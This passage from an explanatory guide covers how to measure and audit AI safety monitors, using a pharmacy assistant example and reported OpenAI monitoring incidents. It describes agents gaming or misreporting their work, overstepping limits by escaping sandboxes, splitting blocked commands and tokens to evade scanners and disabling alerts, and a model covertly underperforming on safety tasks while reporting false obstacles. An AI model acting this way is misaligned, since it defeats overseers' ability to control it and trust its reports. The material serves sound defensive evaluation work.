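If half the answers had been harmful and the pharmacists had still disagreed on 20 answers, kappa would have been 0.96. Kappa can fall when either verdict is rare. In *SARSteer*, the judge's verdicts matched people's on 90.8% of responses, and kappa was 0.81 because 37% of the responses were unsafe. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model judge's verdicts matched experts' on 78% to 87% of mental-health dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Those dialogues came from harmful categories, so safe verdicts were probably rare.

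Some statisticians consider kappa too harsh. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports critics' objection that kappa treats raters as if they were always guessing. Two experts who both recognise that nearly every answer is safe therefore get little credit for agreeing. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that a popular alternative, AC1, stays close to the raw agreement when one verdict dominates.

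This is a serious drawback when the danger is rare. AC1 for the two pharmacists is 0.98, and it would still be 0.98 if each had marked 10 answers harmful and they had not agreed on any of them. Kappa would fall to about −0.01 in that case. No single score is enough here, so the pharmacy should publish all four counts from the table.

### Checking what an agent does

The customer never sees the refill request, so the pharmacy needs separate checks for actions:

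- *Tool call.* Do the drug, strength and quantity match the prescription?
- *Permission.* Did the customer ask for a refill, and does the prescription allow another one?
- *Changed records.* Does the ordering system contain exactly one new order, and is the rest of the customer's file unchanged?
- *Report.* The assistant told the customer that a refill was on its way. Does the log contain an accepted order?

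Fixed rules can handle most of this. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) used rules to check tool arguments, results and changed records, and used a model judge only where a violation depended on the meaning of the request or action. It counted a trajectory as unsafe if the agent carried out at least one violating action, and did not count blocked actions. The pharmacy should record blocked actions separately, or it won't notice if the assistant starts attempting more wrong orders. The study also left out trajectories that had unresolved judgements and no confirmed violation. If unclear cases are more often unsafe than clear ones, leaving them out makes the system look safer than it is.

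An agent's report on its work needs checking because it is only more text from the model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents. Of the misalignment episodes found in those sessions, 22.58% were inaccurate self-reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that most of the episodes took developers' effort and reduced their trust rather than causing damage. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can also be wrong when the task succeeds. For example, the refill might arrive on time even though the assistant never made the interaction check it claimed.

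In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted code that could run when a coding agent loaded what seemed to be an ordinary software module. The code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed some awareness of the risk in 46 of them, but mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports, some of which falsely denied that the code had run. Inspecting the files afterwards was also unreliable because some agents had deleted or overwritten the evidence, so the researchers used file-system logs independent of the agents to establish what had happened. For the same reason, the software that carries out the pharmacy's refill requests should write the log, and the assistant shouldn't have permission to edit it.

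### When safe steps form an unsafe trajectory

A sequence of actions can violate a safety rule even if each action is safe in its immediate context and passes every check. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document and then sends an email. Both actions are normal, but if the document contains passwords, the email may leak them.

Suppose the pharmacy allows up to 28 tablets per refill request. A customer asks for 112, and the ordering agent rejects the request. The assistant then sends four requests for 28 tablets each. A monitor that looks at one request at a time would pass all four. To catch this, the pharmacy could add up the tablets ordered for each customer over a month. It could also look for a rejected action followed by several smaller ones that achieve the same result, which would cover cases where nobody had set a monthly limit.

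The timing of a review also matters. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of 1,139 trajectories for testing safety monitors, is motivated by the problem that reviews of whole trajectories usually happen only after the agent has finished. By then, all four packets could be in the post, whereas a monitor that kept a running total could stop the second request.

### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

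In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews whole trajectories from its own staff's coding agents. These agents are a demanding case because they can access some company systems and may read, or try to change, the code behind their safeguards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read all messages, chains of thought, tool calls and tool results. It reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, assigned a category and severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, was not monitored.

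Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff who were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, reserved for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. (What a count of zero can establish is a question for the later section on rates.)

One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including building a forbidden command in small pieces so that no single step looked suspicious. It eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them, which made such incidents less common but did not end them.

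The monitor caught every incident that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees probably report the incidents that are easiest to notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test with deliberate sabotage, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

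Critics also objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself. If the model began to scheme, it might not report copies of itself. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to measure collusion. He defended using mainly the most capable models for now, and said that several monitors, including older models, reviewed each trajectory. He also said that most of the misalignment OpenAI had seen came from models being too intent on finishing a task.

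Using older models as monitors makes it less likely that models will deliberately coordinate to leave violations unreported, but it offers less protection against shared blind spots. Models from one developer may have been trained on similar data, so they could all miss the same kind of violation. A monitor from another developer, or fixed rules applied to the log, would provide a more independent check.

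### Failures in long-running use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them to the public site GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its work.

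In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor could therefore read the evidence easily, but only if it looked beyond the individual commands.

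OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also gave users a clearer view of the model's actions and added a monitor that follows the trajectory as it develops. This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. The March system reviewed sessions only after they ended, which would be too late for a model that works for days.

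To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It gave no counts, so outsiders can't calculate recall. The model did not always repeat its original misbehaviour, because outputs vary and the reconstructions were imperfect.

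The severity judgement is also debatable. One of the low-severity misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. Its severity would be low on a scale based on outcomes, but the pharmacy's rubric is based on what could have happened, which would depend on what else was running on the machine.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following several weeks. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing and its candour, but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for models that keep trying to escape their restrictions. He warned that repeatedly patching individual failures could leave the underlying problem in place. OpenAI trained the model as well as monitoring it, so the criticism applies most strongly to any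 future version that still misbehaves and has to be stopped by a monitor. By October 2026, OpenAI had extended the approach to a layered system of probes, reviewer models and investigative agents, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

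## Combining the checks and testing whether they work

At the prices given earlier, having pharmacists grade all 10,000 of the month's answers would cost about $20,000. The pharmacy can cut that cost by more than 99% by using cheap checks to choose which answers pharmacists grade. But it will then miss some dangerous answers and find others late, so it has to test how often that happens.

### Why cheap, sensitive checks come first

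Suppose 20 of the 10,000 answers are dangerous, and the pharmacy checks answers in three stages. Each stage examines only the answers that the previous stage passed on.

| Stage | Answers examined | Dangerous answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 10,000 | 19 of 20 | 500 | Almost nothing |
| Model judge | 519 | 17 of 19 | 30 | $13 |
| Pharmacist | 47 | 16 of 17 | 0 | $94 |

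The process costs about $107 and finds 16 of the 20 dangerous answers, a recall of 80%. Without the probe, the judge would examine all 10,000 answers for $250. At the same error rates, it would send the pharmacist 18 dangerous answers instead of 17, along with about 600 false alarms, and the total cost would rise to nearly $1,500.

The probe should be sensitive because a false alarm costs little and a miss can be disastrous. The judge can dismiss most false alarms for 2.5 cents each, but a dangerous answer that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the judge or the pharmacist. Suppose the pharmacy raised the probe's threshold so that it flagged 100 harmless answers instead of 500, but only 15 dangerous ones instead of 19. The pharmacy would save about $65 a month, but the probe would miss four more dangerous answers.

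Each stage also adds delay. The probe takes milliseconds and the judge takes seconds, but a pharmacist might need an hour to get to a case. If the pharmacy held back the 519 flagged answers until the judge had finished, about one customer in twenty would wait a few seconds. Customers whose answers were among the 47 that then went to a pharmacist would wait much longer. If the pharmacy instead sends every answer immediately and checks it later, a customer may swallow the tablets before anyone reads the alert.

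OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes "defense in depth", in which other protections help if one fails. A sandbox and a monitor can back each other up in this way because they work separately. Adding stages to a monitor does not add this kind of protection. Each stage of the pharmacy's process can only discard cases, so a later stage can't recover a case that an earlier one missed. A reviewer will see a missed case only if it arrives by another route, such as a customer's complaint or a random sample.

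### The system OpenAI described in October 2026

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after its agents escaped their sandbox during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. (A later section explains how the agents worked together.) OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) sets out four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. NDTV Profit and the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI describe how the layers work.

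Layer 0 consists of activation probes, set to catch as many cases as possible even though this causes more false alarms. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next layer. The sample has only a 5% chance of including any single act the probes miss, but if they miss 100 separate acts of the same kind, the chance of including at least one is over 99%. The sample is therefore much better at revealing a kind of misbehaviour the probes repeatedly miss than at catching every instance of it.

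Two workloads skip the probes and go straight to layer 1: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of OpenAI's most capable models, and OpenAI staff's use of its coding agent, Codex. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Reviewing everything from these workloads costs more, but avoids losing cases that the probes would have missed.

Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For the two workloads that skip the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how much an agent could do between checks during a long turn.

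Layer 2 is an investigative agent that can read the whole history, look up the purpose of an evaluation and run code in an isolated environment. This context can change the verdict, since attacking a server might have been the assigned task in a cybersecurity test. A security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, such as a sandbox escape, and an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

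Layer 3 covers sensitive workloads, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use. It compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents. If a transcript mentions only local files but the network log records a connection to an outside server, the mismatch is a reason to alert someone. For workloads without this layer, the security investigator can alert people directly.

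Responders examine the evidence and the affected systems, then try to contain the incident. Where OpenAI has switched on paging, high-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the workload automatically.

Most of this system covers training, evaluation and internal use. Only part of external use is covered:

| Setting | Coverage | Who receives urgent alerts |
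|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Every run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's responders, at any hour for its most capable models |
| Evaluations | Every evaluation of those models | OpenAI's responders, in working hours |
| Internal Codex use | All traffic | Nobody, because paging is off |
| External use | Some tool use of models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold | The user, or a business customer's own security team |

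OpenAI also monitors most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Outside the company, the system covers requests with tools made through the Responses API, but not those made through Chat Completions, another programming interface. The monitor can also have less context for some customers because OpenAI has promised not to retain their data. By 18 November, OpenAI described its monitoring of frontier models as covering "most internal and external deployment settings". If the pharmacy's assistant used a less capable model or Chat Completions, the external system described in October would not examine it, so the pharmacy would need its own monitor.

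The monitors run in parallel with training, so training doesn't have to wait for an investigation, but an agent can continue to misbehave until the system or a responder stops it. A flag does not change the model's reward, because OpenAI had seen agents continue to exploit their rewards while hiding the misconduct from their reasoning.

### Planting known cases

The most direct way to estimate a monitor's recall is to give it cases already known to be dangerous. The pharmacy could write 100 conversations in which the assistant recommends a dangerous dose to a fictitious customer, and mix them into the day's traffic. The pharmacists shouldn't know which cases are planted, or they might read them more carefully than usual. Suppose the probe flags 95, the judge forwards 85 of those to the pharmacists, and the pharmacists confirm 80. The estimated overall recall is then 80%, and the judge loses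 the most cases (10, compared with 5 each for the probe and the pharmacists).

The software should label planted cases in a field that neither the monitors nor the pharmacists can read. Analysts can then exclude these cases from the error rate, and the ordering agent can avoid sending real tablets for them.

This test covers only failures the tester thought of, and real ones may be less obvious. If the pharmacy adjusts its judge until it catches all 100 planted cases, the score will no longer predict how well the judge handles new ones. The pharmacy should keep some cases back for a final test.

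OpenAI tests its current monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Diario TI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on the related models GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. This was partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. OpenAI's description again included no detection rates.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a model's task or environment, observe its response and adapt their next attempt. This produces less predictable cases than a script would, and gives the safeguards real misbehaviour to detect. In these audits, models have used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

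### Replaying a recorded incident

In a replay, the operator feeds the record of a past incident to the current monitor. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene.

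A replay like this overstates how well the monitor works. OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to this incident, so it already knew what the monitor needed to detect. A replay is also only possible for a known incident, and an attack that left fewer traces might still be undiscovered. The recorded agents could not change their behaviour in response to the monitor. The result also does not include a false-alarm rate, and a monitor that raised an alert every half-hour, whatever the agents did, would have done equally well.

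The replay also doesn't test whether anyone would have acted on the alert. The incident began in evaluations, and under the October arrangements, alerts from evaluations page people only in working hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, unless it was one of the critical alerts that pause the workload automatically.

OpenAI did not run its misalignment monitors during the original evaluations, according to Diario TI. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. It also concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, more accurate monitors would not have helped unless they were also running during the evaluations.

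A live case from September is stronger evidence than the replay because nobody had scripted it. During a training run, a model gained internet access from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most capable models while it strengthened containment.

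The monitors flagged the model only after it was online, so they limited the incident but did not prevent it. The breach also happened in training, the only workload whose alerts can wake someone at night. Catching it was one success that OpenAI chose to publicise, so it doesn't show how many similar breaches, if any, the monitors missed.

### Reviewing cases that no monitor flagged

Planted cases and replays are based on known failures. To find unknown ones, people have to read some of the unflagged cases.

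Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of how people noticed a failure that the monitors had not flagged as misalignment. On safety research tasks, Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of the sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform.

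OpenAI then compared Astra's work on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the tasks were framed as safety research, and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities work. This pattern would be hard to prove from any one session, because a model can also abandon a good solution by mistake.

A model reviewing a random 5% of activity might not detect this kind of failure, so some of the sample should go to people who know the work well enough to notice when it is oddly poor.

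Reviewers can sample some stages more heavily than others. In the pharmacy's example month, two of the 472 answers the judge discarded were dangerous, compared with one of the 9,481 the probe left unflagged. A discarded answer was therefore about 40 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one, so the pharmacists should read a larger share of the discarded answers.

Users' reactions can also point to unflagged failures. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to find signs in conversations that a model had failed its user, even if the user hadn't realised it. At the pharmacy, a reply such as "but the packet says one tablet" would be a useful sign. But a customer who trusts a dangerous answer may say thank you, so the pharmacy would still need a random sample.

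### Auditing coverage

A monitor can't flag activity that never reaches it. A coverage audit compares the monitor's records with an independent count of everything the system did. If the developer bills the pharmacy for 10,000 answers and the monitor has examined 9,000, coverage is 90%. If the monitor's recall is 80% on the answers it examines, it would find 72% of all dangerous answers, assuming they are equally common among the unexamined answers. They may be more common there if, for instance, the missing answers come from a new app that nobody has tested properly.

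*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. For three weeks from 21 July, OpenAI gave them access to its internal code and its monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They estimated how much of the agents' activity was monitored, looked for ways agents could disable or subvert the monitoring, and found several new vulnerabilities.

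*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. METR roughly estimated the share at 75% to 94% for agents using the Responses API internally with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.

Traffic that is eligible for monitoring may still go unmonitored. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If both Codex figures apply to the same period, the monitor may have examined only about 89% of the traffic (0.992 × 0.90). In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic was unmonitored. That may have been accurate at the time, but the difference is a good reason for outsiders to check an operator's coverage figures.

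The exercise was a pilot, and OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential. The pilot covered the system only up to 21 July, before the expansion. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the vulnerabilities and is still working on one, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

Coverage can also shrink after an audit. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during ordinary coding tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that does not meet this requirement. The pharmacy could apply a similar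 rule by having the ordering agent reject any refill request that lacks a record of a completed check.

### Too many alerts, and who can stop the system

Suppose the pharmacy's monitor sends a pharmacist 20 alerts an hour and each takes four minutes to check. The pharmacist can check only 15 an hour, so the queue grows by five every hour. After eight hours there are 40 unread alerts and a new one will wait 2 hours and 40 minutes, so it is of little use that the monitor can flag a dangerous answer in seconds.

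False alarms cause the same problem at OpenAI. According to Diario TI, they prevent the company from paging people around the clock for every workload, so most paging stops outside working hours. Help Net Security adds that only alerts at the highest severity level page the security team immediately. These limits make the remaining alerts more likely to get attention, but they also make it more important to grade severity correctly, because an alert wrongly graded below the top level could wait until morning or longer.

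The pharmacy can shorten the queue without raising the threshold by combining flags that have the same cause. If one misprinted leaflet causes 200 flags, a single alert can give the leaflet's name, the number of customers and a few examples. The pharmacy can also sort alerts by what could happen in the next hour, so that an order about to leave the warehouse comes before an answer from last week.

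People may also see a warning and fail to act on it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws before the July breach. An alert log should therefore record when someone opened each alert, what they decided and why. Without those entries, an investigator can't tell whether the monitor missed an incident or the team ignored it.

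Whoever reads an alert needs the authority to stop the system. The pharmacy can hold a single suspicious refill automatically, because a mistaken hold usually delays the customer only briefly. Shutting down the whole assistant affects every customer, so a person should decide. The pharmacist on duty should be able to do it without finding a manager first. Restarting is less urgent, so it could require a second person's approval.

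The pharmacy also needs a rule for alerts that nobody answers. OpenAI is working on one that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would remove much of the danger of an alert going unanswered on a Friday evening, but any false alarm outside working hours could then halt legitimate work.

OpenAI's system does not routinely send flagged cases from external use to OpenAI staff. Where it supports automatic intervention, it can pause the conversation and give the user information to review. A programmer may be able to judge whether an agent should have deleted a file, but a pharmacy customer can't be expected to judge whether a dose is safe, so the pharmacy should send such cases to a pharmacist.

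### Independent checks

The checks also need to be independent of each other. If the probe, the judge and the alerting software all run on one server, a single fault can disable them together. One lesson in OpenAI's incident report is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent. The network logs in layer 3 provide an independent check as long as the agent can't edit them.

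Outsiders have found incidents without access to OpenAI's monitors. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two researchers searching the internet found about 15,000 edits on a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that another independent researcher found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site in May, two months before the breach. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but the researchers told Reuters that the activity seemed to go beyond what OpenAI's August report described.

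OpenAI has since introduced a voluntary system for disclosing such cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Voluntary reports are useful, but outsiders can't tell from them how many cases the company left out.

Evaluators with inside access can examine some of what the company leaves out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek, describes a planned four-month pilot at OpenAI. Six specialists from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will have access to some source code, training data and intermediate model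 versions to look for signs of covert sabotage by models.

OpenAI can limit the specialists' access for security, technical or commercial reasons. It can also have confidential data and some evidence removed from their two reports, though it can't suppress a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. Readers could therefore get an unfavourable conclusion without all the evidence they need to check it.

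A pharmacy is unlikely to attract a team like this, but it can get some of the benefit cheaply. A pharmacist from another company could write the planted cases and keep the answers secret until the test is over. The same person could draw the random sample of unflagged conversations, so nobody responsible for the assistant decides which of its answers are checked again.

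## From flagged cases to estimated rates

The pharmacy wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers give a dangerous dose. Its monitor only counts flagged answers, and that count includes false alarms and omits dangerous answers the monitor missed. The pharmacy has to correct for both errors before it can state a rate.

### Why most flags can be false

The number of false alarms depends on specificity, the share of safe cases that a monitor leaves unflagged. Suppose a national chain adopts the assistant, which then handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. One in 10,000 is unsafe, and the monitor has 90% recall and 99% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 unsafe conversations. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, so precision is 0.9%.

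The general formula divides the correct flags by all flags:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Precision therefore depends heavily on the traffic, even if the monitor stays the same:

| Prevalence | Precision at 90% recall and 99% specificity |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

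A vendor could test this monitor on a set in which half the conversations are unsafe and truthfully report 99% precision, but on the chain's traffic more than 99% of the flags would be wrong. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.99% for half the flags to be right.

### Correcting a flag rate

If the chain knows its monitor's recall and specificity, it can work backwards from the share of conversations flagged. That share is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

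flag rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose the monitor flags 1.2% of conversations and has 90% recall. The answer then depends almost entirely on specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
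|---|---|
| 98.5% | −0.34% (impossible) |
| 98.8% | 0% |
| 99.0% | 0.22% |
| 99.5% | 0.78% |

Raising the specificity used in the formula from 99% to 99.5% more than triples the estimate. The formula's numerator is the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate, and these are nearly equal when unsafe cases are rare, so a small error in either can be as large as the difference between them. Errors in recall matter much less. At 99% specificity, lowering recall from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 0.22% to 0.25%.

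Measuring specificity precisely enough requires many labelled conversations. If pharmacists label 1,000 safe conversations and the monitor wrongly flags 10, measured specificity is 99%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The estimated prevalence could then be anything from zero to about 0.8%. Narrowing the margin of error on specificity to 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 labelled conversations. That would still be too imprecise to check a claimed prevalence of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), because the margin is ten times as large as the claimed rate.

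Specificity can also change after calibration. In the study described earlier, the judge's false alarms tripled when researchers gave an agent memory. An operator who kept using the old specificity would count the extra false alarms as unsafe conversations.

### Reviewing samples of flagged and unflagged conversations

A more reliable approach is to have people review a random sample of the flagged conversations and another of the unflagged ones. Suppose the chain does this in a month when unsafe conversations are more common:

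| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Found unsafe | Estimated total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 49,500 | 5 | 100 |

The reviewers read 5% of the conversations in each group, so each unsafe one they find counts as 20. The estimated total is 1,100 unsafe conversations, a prevalence of 0.11%. The monitor flagged about 1,000 of them, so its estimated recall is 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 91%.

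The recall figure depends heavily on the five unsafe conversations that the monitor missed. Statisticians use the Poisson distribution for counts of rare, independent events. Under that distribution, a count of five is consistent, at the 95% level, with an expected count of about 1.6 to 11.7. Multiplying by 20 gives 32 to 233 missed conversations, or a recall of roughly 81% to 97%. This range ignores uncertainty about the 1,000 flagged cases, which would widen it only slightly.

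The estimated total of 1,100 unsafe conversations has a margin of error of about 270 either way, and about 90% of the variance comes from having reviewed only 500 flagged conversations. If the chain moved 4,500 reviews from the unflagged group to the flagged one, the margin would shrink to about 110 with the same total number of reviews. The chain should therefore decide whether it cares more about prevalence or recall before it divides up the reviews.

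At the earlier price of $2 a review, having pharmacists read the unflagged sample would cost $99,000. The chain could have a model judge read it first for about $1,200. A judge with 99% specificity would send the pharmacists about 495 safe conversations along with the few unsafe ones it caught, and checking them all would cost another $1,000. But if the judge overlooks half of the cases that the monitor missed, the five that the pharmacists confirm represent ten. The estimated number of missed conversations then doubles to 200, and estimated recall drops to 83%. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions.

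### Choosing which conversations to review

Splitting conversations into flagged and unflagged uses very little of what the operator knows about them. A conversation that scored just below the monitor's threshold is more worth reviewing than one about opening hours. The operator can give it a higher chance of selection and still get an unbiased estimate by recording each verdict as 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe and dividing it by that conversation's chance of selection. An unsafe conversation with a 50% chance of selection then counts as 2, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100.

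The estimate can be badly wrong if the operator is confident that some unsafe conversations are safe and so gives them a very low chance of selection. If an unsafe conversation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection is selected, it adds 10,000 to the estimated number of unsafe conversations. If no such conversation is selected, the estimate will probably be too low.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which audits language models that label online comments, limits this risk in two ways. It samples comments using a small statistical model that predicts each comment's correct label from the audited labeller's score, other classifiers' scores, and features such as the comment's depth in its thread. First, the researchers pull uncertain predictions towards 50%, so that a wrong prediction from a model fitted to a few hundred labels can't leave a comment with almost no chance of selection. Second, they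 draw a fixed share of every batch uniformly at random. If that share is 20%, every comment keeps at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, and the variance of the estimate is at most about five times what uniform sampling would give with the same model. After a pilot, they collect labels in four waves and refit the model each time.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI introduces LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. Logistic classifiers use the same kind of formula as a linear probe. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, like the ones Clio groups into clusters. The name suggests a loop in which a classifier that needs little compute selects conversations, a reasoning model judges them, and its judgments are used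 to improve the classifier.

A loop like that could find many more unsafe conversations per dollar than a random sample. But as with event-triggered logs, the share of unsafe conversations in the loop's sample would overstate their share of the traffic. To estimate the rate across all traffic from this sample, the operator has to know each selected conversation's chance of selection, and every conversation must have had some chance of being selected.

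### What zero severe alerts can establish

If reviewers fully check n randomly chosen cases and find nothing unsafe, the true rate of unsafe cases could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the rate. This approximation is called the rule of three.

Sheahan and Carroll used the same arithmetic to calculate how rare a behaviour could be and still be likely to appear in 100,000 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

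To support its claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, the pharmacy would need 30,000 fully checked answers with no dangerous doses, at a cost of about $60,000. If reviewers found one dangerous dose, the bound would rise to about 4.7 ÷ n and the pharmacy would need 47,000 answers in total. The pharmacy could easily fail this test even if its claim were true. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, a sample of 30,000 would have only a 22% chance of containing no dangerous doses.

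If a monitor does the checking instead of a perfect reviewer, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × recall). For example, OpenAI reported that none of its coding agents' real conversations, across tens of millions of trajectories, triggered the highest-severity alert. If we take n as a round 10 million, the upper bound is 3 severe cases per 10 million with perfect recall, 30 with 10% recall and 300 with 1% recall.

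OpenAI had no reliable figure for the monitor's recall in real traffic, and the monitor's perfect score on the easier sabotage test can't safely replace it. The formula must also use recall for the highest severity level. A monitor might flag 95% of all misbehaviour and still miss most coherent scheming, because a scheming model would try to avoid detection. The count would also omit any severe case that the monitor flagged but graded as moderate.

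The report of zero alerts is therefore good evidence that obvious, severe misbehaviour was rare in the traffic the monitor examined, but little evidence about severe misbehaviour that the monitor couldn't recognise.

### When cases are not independent

The rule of three and the Poisson interval require independent cases, but errors in one customer's conversations often have the same cause. If her saved note contains the wrong strength, the assistant may get all her refills wrong.

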